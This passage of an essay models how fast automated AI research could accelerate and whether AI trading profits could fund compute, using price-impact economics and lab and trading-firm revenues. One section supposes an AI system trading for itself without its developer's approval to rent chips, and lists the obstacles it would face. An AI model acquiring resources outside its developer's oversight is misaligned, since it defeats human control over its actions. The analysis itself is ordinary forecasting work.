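where *L* is the amount of research labour, *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *a* is the relative importance of labour. Doubling software efficiency doubles *L* but leaves *C* alone, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last. Progress now accelerates only if *a* is greater than 1/*r*. For an *r* of 1.4, labour would need a weight of more than 0.71.

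A survey at OpenAI allows a rough estimate of the weight *a*. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If those two cuts would do equal harm, the formula gives *a* as about 0.41. At that weight, *r* would have to exceed 2.4, the top of Epoch AI's range. With *r* at 1.4, ten doublings would take about 31 months instead of five. The survey question was hypothetical and concerned the teams of 2026, so the estimate only suggests that computing power already matters more than staff.

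Forethought's main reply is that experiments also come to need less computing power. Better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so the same chips can run more experiments. If every doubling of software efficiency also halved the computing power needed for an experiment, *C* would in effect double along with *L*, and the original condition, *r* above 1, would apply again.

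This works for experiments of a fixed size, but less well for those that must be nearly as large as the newest model, because laboratories tend to use efficiency gains to train larger models. Automated researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, but that again requires the judgement they are worst at.

METR's findings at Anthropic count somewhat against the objection. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the pace there roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so nobody has yet observed what happens when it stays fixed. Greenblatt expects that growth to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investment reaches its limits.

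### Waiting for training runs

Training time is a separate limit. If every doubling required a new model that took three months to train, ten doublings would take two and a half years, even if the automated researchers did all their thinking instantly.

A laboratory could shorten this by combining many improvements in one training run. With three or four doublings in each new model, ten doublings would take about nine months. It could also use efficiency gains to shorten the runs themselves. If the first run took three months and each later run took half as long as the one before, an endless series would take six months. But an efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to train a larger and more capable model.

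Feedback delay also limits learning from quarterly company results. Greater skill can't shorten a company's quarter, but the software loop may be able to shorten its own delay.

### What takeoff in months would require

For AI research to carry AI from roughly human level to far beyond it within months, several things would have to be true together:

- AI systems would have to do nearly all of the research. To fit a year's work into a month, they would have to take over at least 92% of it, and the last part to go would probably be the choice of what to study.
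- Returns to research effort would have to stay high enough to outrun diminishing returns over many doublings, with little new hardware.
- Experiments and training runs would have to get cheaper and shorter about as quickly as the software improved.
- The gains would have to reach most tasks, including those that are hard to check, and they would have to make AI systems more capable as well as cheaper to run. A thousand times as many researchers of human ability could still all miss the same idea.

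The first of these conditions is the furthest from being met, though its published numbers are changing fastest. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extends that trend and finds near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than what Claude already leads, but a laboratory would probably hand over the tasks that are easiest to do and check first.

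Greenblatt's forecasts from March 2026 were slower. He put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%. His median estimate was that AI would take about 1.75 years to go from contributing more to AI research than all human researchers together to beating the top human experts in every important field of research that people can do remotely. Progress has since been faster than he expected, which is a reason to shorten that estimate, but it would have to shrink considerably for the transition to take only months.

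## Could trading profits speed up AI development?

If computing power limits the pace of AI research, more money can speed it up. An AI system that trades better than anyone else could compound its capital by reinvesting its profits. Its owner could then buy computing power to train a better AI, which might also be a better trader. This could work even if trading skill didn't transfer to other tasks, because the profits could pay for research in any field.

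Even a trader who could double a small account every month couldn't keep doing so as the account grew, because larger orders get worse prices. Doubling in a month means gaining about 3.4% every trading day. The argument is appealing because, at that rate, a million dollars would pass a billion in ten months and reach about a trillion in twenty.

### How price impact limits a trader

Suppose a trader buys an amount *Q* of a share whose total daily trading is *V*. On average the order pushes the price up by roughly

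$$I \approx Y\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of the share's price change in a day, and *Y* is a constant near 1. This is the square-root law of price impact. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) notes that it held approximately across studies that had measured impact in quite different ways.

If the trader's edge is *e* and *Y* is 1, the profit on the order is

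$$Q\left(e-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}\right)$$

The table applies this to a share with $1 billion of daily trading, a daily volatility of 2% and an edge of 0.2%.

| Order | Share of daily volume | Impact | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.1% | 0.06% | $1,400 |
| $4.4 million | 0.44% | 0.13% | $3,000 |
| $10 million | 1% | 0.20% | zero |
| $20 million | 2% | 0.28% | −$16,600 |

At 1% of daily volume, price impact cancels the whole edge. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) shows that, under the square-root law, profit on any large order is greatest when impact takes two-thirds of the edge, which here happens at about 0.44% of daily volume. A strategy's capacity is the amount of money at which its profit peaks. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) explains that capacity would be unlimited if trading costs rose only in proportion to the amount traded. It is finite because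 impact makes each extra dollar more expensive to trade than the last.

The example overstates the cost of buying by charging the whole order at the final price, although a trader who splits up the order buys the first pieces more cheaply. It also understates the total cost by leaving out the cost of selling the shares again. The order sizes do fall within the range where *Co-impact* (2018) found that the law holds fairly well, between 0.1% and 10% of daily volume.

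The best evidence for the law comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which used eight years of records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Price impact grew with order size raised to an average power of 0.489 across shares and 0.493 across the 1,293 most active traders. Both are within statistical error of 0.5, the power that corresponds to a square root. The constant *Y* averaged 0.84 across shares and 1.5 across traders, which would put the most profitable order in the example between 0.2% and 0.6% of daily volume.

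The results for individual traders suggest that skill doesn't exempt anyone from the square-root law. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports this with a test on Tokyo data. Traders' identities were shuffled at random to create artificial large orders from unrelated trades, and these had the same impact as real ones. The market seems to respond to the trades themselves, regardless of who makes them or what that trader knows. A superhuman trader might lower the constant by timing its orders better, but nothing in the data suggests it could avoid the square-root relationship.

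Trading profits compound only until the trader reaches the market's capacity, after which income is fixed. Starting with $1 million in the example share, a trader would reach the most profitable order size after about two doublings. Trading a hundred such shares would raise the limit a hundredfold, which adds fewer than seven doublings. After that, one trade a day in each share would earn about $75 million a year, however much money the trader had.

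Real strategies can absorb much less money. *Alpha-R1* (2025) used a language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose which trading signals to follow in Chinese shares. It estimated that the strategy could handle 10 to 100 million yuan, or about $1.5 million to $15 million, among smaller companies. Factors other than price impact also reduce profits. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) applied the square-root law to all the funds that follow price trends and calculated that their trading costs were too small to explain the collapse in their profits.

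### What the best traders earn

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, has one of the best records in investing. It earned about 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees between 1988 and 2024, according to *Renaissance Technologies*, a profile on the personal-finance site Freenance. The fund accepts money only from current and former employees, and Renaissance keeps it at about $10 billion by paying out the excess.

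$10 billion compounding at 39% a year would grow to about $270 billion in a decade. The employees who own the fund would gain from that growth, so the cap is good evidence that they think Medallion couldn't invest much more at close to the same return. The returns themselves are less certain. Bawa (2026) points out in *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC* that, according to Renaissance's own filing, nobody independent values any of Medallion's assets, while independent parties value 99% of the assets in its funds that take outside money.

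Taken at face value, a 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year. The largest trading firms make more. Jane Street took in $39.6 billion in 2025, more than any investment bank, according to Sen of Reuters. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, put its 2026 revenue through mid-August at over $40 billion, even after the July loss in the title. Citadel Securities' net trading revenue passed $15 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to 星島日報's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026).

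These figures overstate what trading skill earns. Jane Street's revenue includes gains on long-term investments, among them a stake in Anthropic, so part of it comes from the AI boom. Revenue also far exceeds profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Citadel Securities kept $3.3 billion of its $7.3 billion in revenue as net income, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*.

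### Next to what AI already costs

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). The Anthropic figures come from a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The totals for trading firms and banks come from Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026).

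| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Medallion, gains before fees | about $6.6 billion | typical year |
| Citadel Securities, revenue | $12.2 billion | 2025 |
| Jane Street, revenue | $39.6 billion | 2025 |
| All trading firms that aren't banks, revenue | $114 billion | 2025 |
| Banks, trading revenue | $260.7 billion | 2025 |
| Anthropic, revenue | $17 billion | one quarter of 2026 |
| Nvidia, revenue | $115.8 billion | one quarter of 2026 |
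| Anthropic, future spending commitments | about $895 billion | several years |

Nvidia sold slightly more in one quarter than all the non-bank trading firms took in during 2025. An AI that captured all of those firms' revenue and all of the banks' trading revenue would take in about $375 billion a year, which is still less than Nvidia's annual sales at their current pace.

The money would be noticeable for a single laboratory. If it built a trading business that took in $60 billion a year, as Jane Street does, and kept 45% of that, as Citadel Securities did in its best quarter, it would make $27 billion a year. Anthropic's current revenue is about $68 billion a year, and covering its commitments would take 33 years of such trading profits. If the money raised the laboratory's computing power by half, its research would go about 27% faster, based on the rough weights for labour and computing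 derived earlier from OpenAI's staff survey.

That would be a worthwhile gain, but it wouldn't keep compounding as a takeoff requires, because trading income levels off when the strategies reach capacity. In the short run, extra money would also affect which laboratory gets the available chips more than how many chips there are. Customers and investors already supply far more money than trading would, so trading profits would probably add little to AI progress as a whole.

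A leading laboratory might not need to wait for trading profits. If it could prove that it had a superhuman AI trader, investors would probably offer it more money up front than the trader could earn in several years.

### A small laboratory, or an AI on its own

Trading profits have already helped create one important AI company, DeepSeek. Liang Wenfeng and a university classmate started an investment firm in 2013 and registered High-Flyer, a fund that trades by computer, in 2015. 凤凰网's *梁文锋带飞同学* (2026) reports that High-Flyer managed more than 100 billion yuan by 2021. That year, High-Flyer put 1 billion yuan, about $150 million, into a computing cluster for AI. Liang also founded DeepSeek, which grew out of this work.

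High-Flyer insisted that its work on general AI was not meant for trading shares. The case supports only the second half of the argument, that trading profits can fund computing power, because people using quantitative methods made the money without superhuman AI. But the case also shows that a sum too small to matter to OpenAI or Google can launch a serious competitor.

DeepSeek no longer relies on that source alone. In June 2026 it closed its first round of outside funding, worth about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang, who made his fortune in trading, contributed around 20 billion yuan himself, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Other investors provided the rest, more than half of the total.

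Trading income is also unreliable. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) reports that High-Flyer's funds returned 57% on average in 2025, but that in July 2026 all nine that published results lost more than 20%. Jane Street's $15 billion loss came in the same month, partly from a stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet on AI. Outside investors were steadier, and in August DeepSeek resumed plans to raise another 50 billion yuan.

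Trading profits could matter most if an AI system were acting for itself, without its developer's approval. It would have no investors or customers, so even modest profits would be a large gain. If an advanced chip rents for $3 an hour, $10 million pays for about 380 chips for a year. That is enough to run many copies of an existing model but far from enough to train a leading one. Price impact would also hardly limit profits of a few million dollars.

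Other obstacles would come first. Brokers have to verify their customers' identities, so the system would need a person or a company to open an account. Some cryptocurrency exchanges skip this check, but many of the coins they list trade so little that even small orders move the price. In the United States, anyone who trades $20 million of shares in a day must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and brokers must block orders that exceed a customer's credit limit. Futures exchanges cap the size of many positions. These rules wouldn't stop a small account, but they make it hard for an account to grow from millions to billions of dollars unnoticed.

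Lenders and regulators can also halt a large trader. Borrowing speeds up compounding, but lenders can demand more collateral when prices fall. Situational Awareness's lenders did this in July, and it had to sell much of its share portfolio to Ken Griffin's Citadel. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) points out that a trader can be right about a price and still run out of money before the market price corrects. In July 2025, India's market regulator temporarily barred Jane Street from trading there and ordered it to deposit about $570 million, alleging that it had manipulated share indexes. Jane Street denied this.

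### If a much better trader finds new profits

All these estimates of the prize come from what people and today's programs have managed to earn. A far better trader might find larger mispricings, or patterns in markets where nobody has looked. The square-root law itself shows how much that could be worth. At the most profitable order size, the profit is

$$\frac{4\,e^{3}\,V}{27\,\sigma^{2}}$$

Profit grows with the cube of the edge, so doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight. For the example share, an edge of 1% instead of 0.2% would raise the best day's profit from $3,000 to $370,000. Patterns unrelated to the existing ones would add further capacity.

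This is the best reply to the capacity argument, but it makes the mastery claim harder to support. Edges of 1% or more are more likely in bets held for weeks or months, where a trader's judgement about a company or an economy has time to be proved right. Such bets give slow feedback, while the trades a system can learn from quickly have small edges and little capacity. A system could instead learn to judge companies and economies in another way, such as practising on forecasting questions, but then it would no longer be learning from fast trading profits.

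*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) derives an upper limit on what a strategy can earn over its lifetime from the amount of information that only the trader has. Trading gradually reveals that information through prices, so to keep its profits growing, a trader has to discover new information faster than its own orders reveal it.

A trading system would clearly support the reply if its percentage returns held up while its capital grew tenfold or more, after subtracting the effects of market movements and gains on long-term investments. The evidence would be stronger if the profits came from markets where other firms earn little, since taking over competitors' business can't increase total trading profits.

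A few hints suggest that capacity is growing. The hedge fund firm D.E. Shaw used to return profits to clients to stop its funds from becoming too large, but it suspended this after strong results in 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *DE Shaw pauses cash returns despite double-digit gains in 2025*. In an internal note about the July losses, a Jane Street partner wrote that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever". Revenue at non-bank trading firms rose 45% in 2025.

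Volatile markets could explain much of the rise in revenue, since they give trading firms more business and wider price gaps to exploit. The analysts who compiled the revenue total said they couldn't tell whether the rise would last. Citadel Securities' revenue fell from $7.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $3.4 billion in the third, which is too large and fast a drop to be explained by a decline in the firm's skill.
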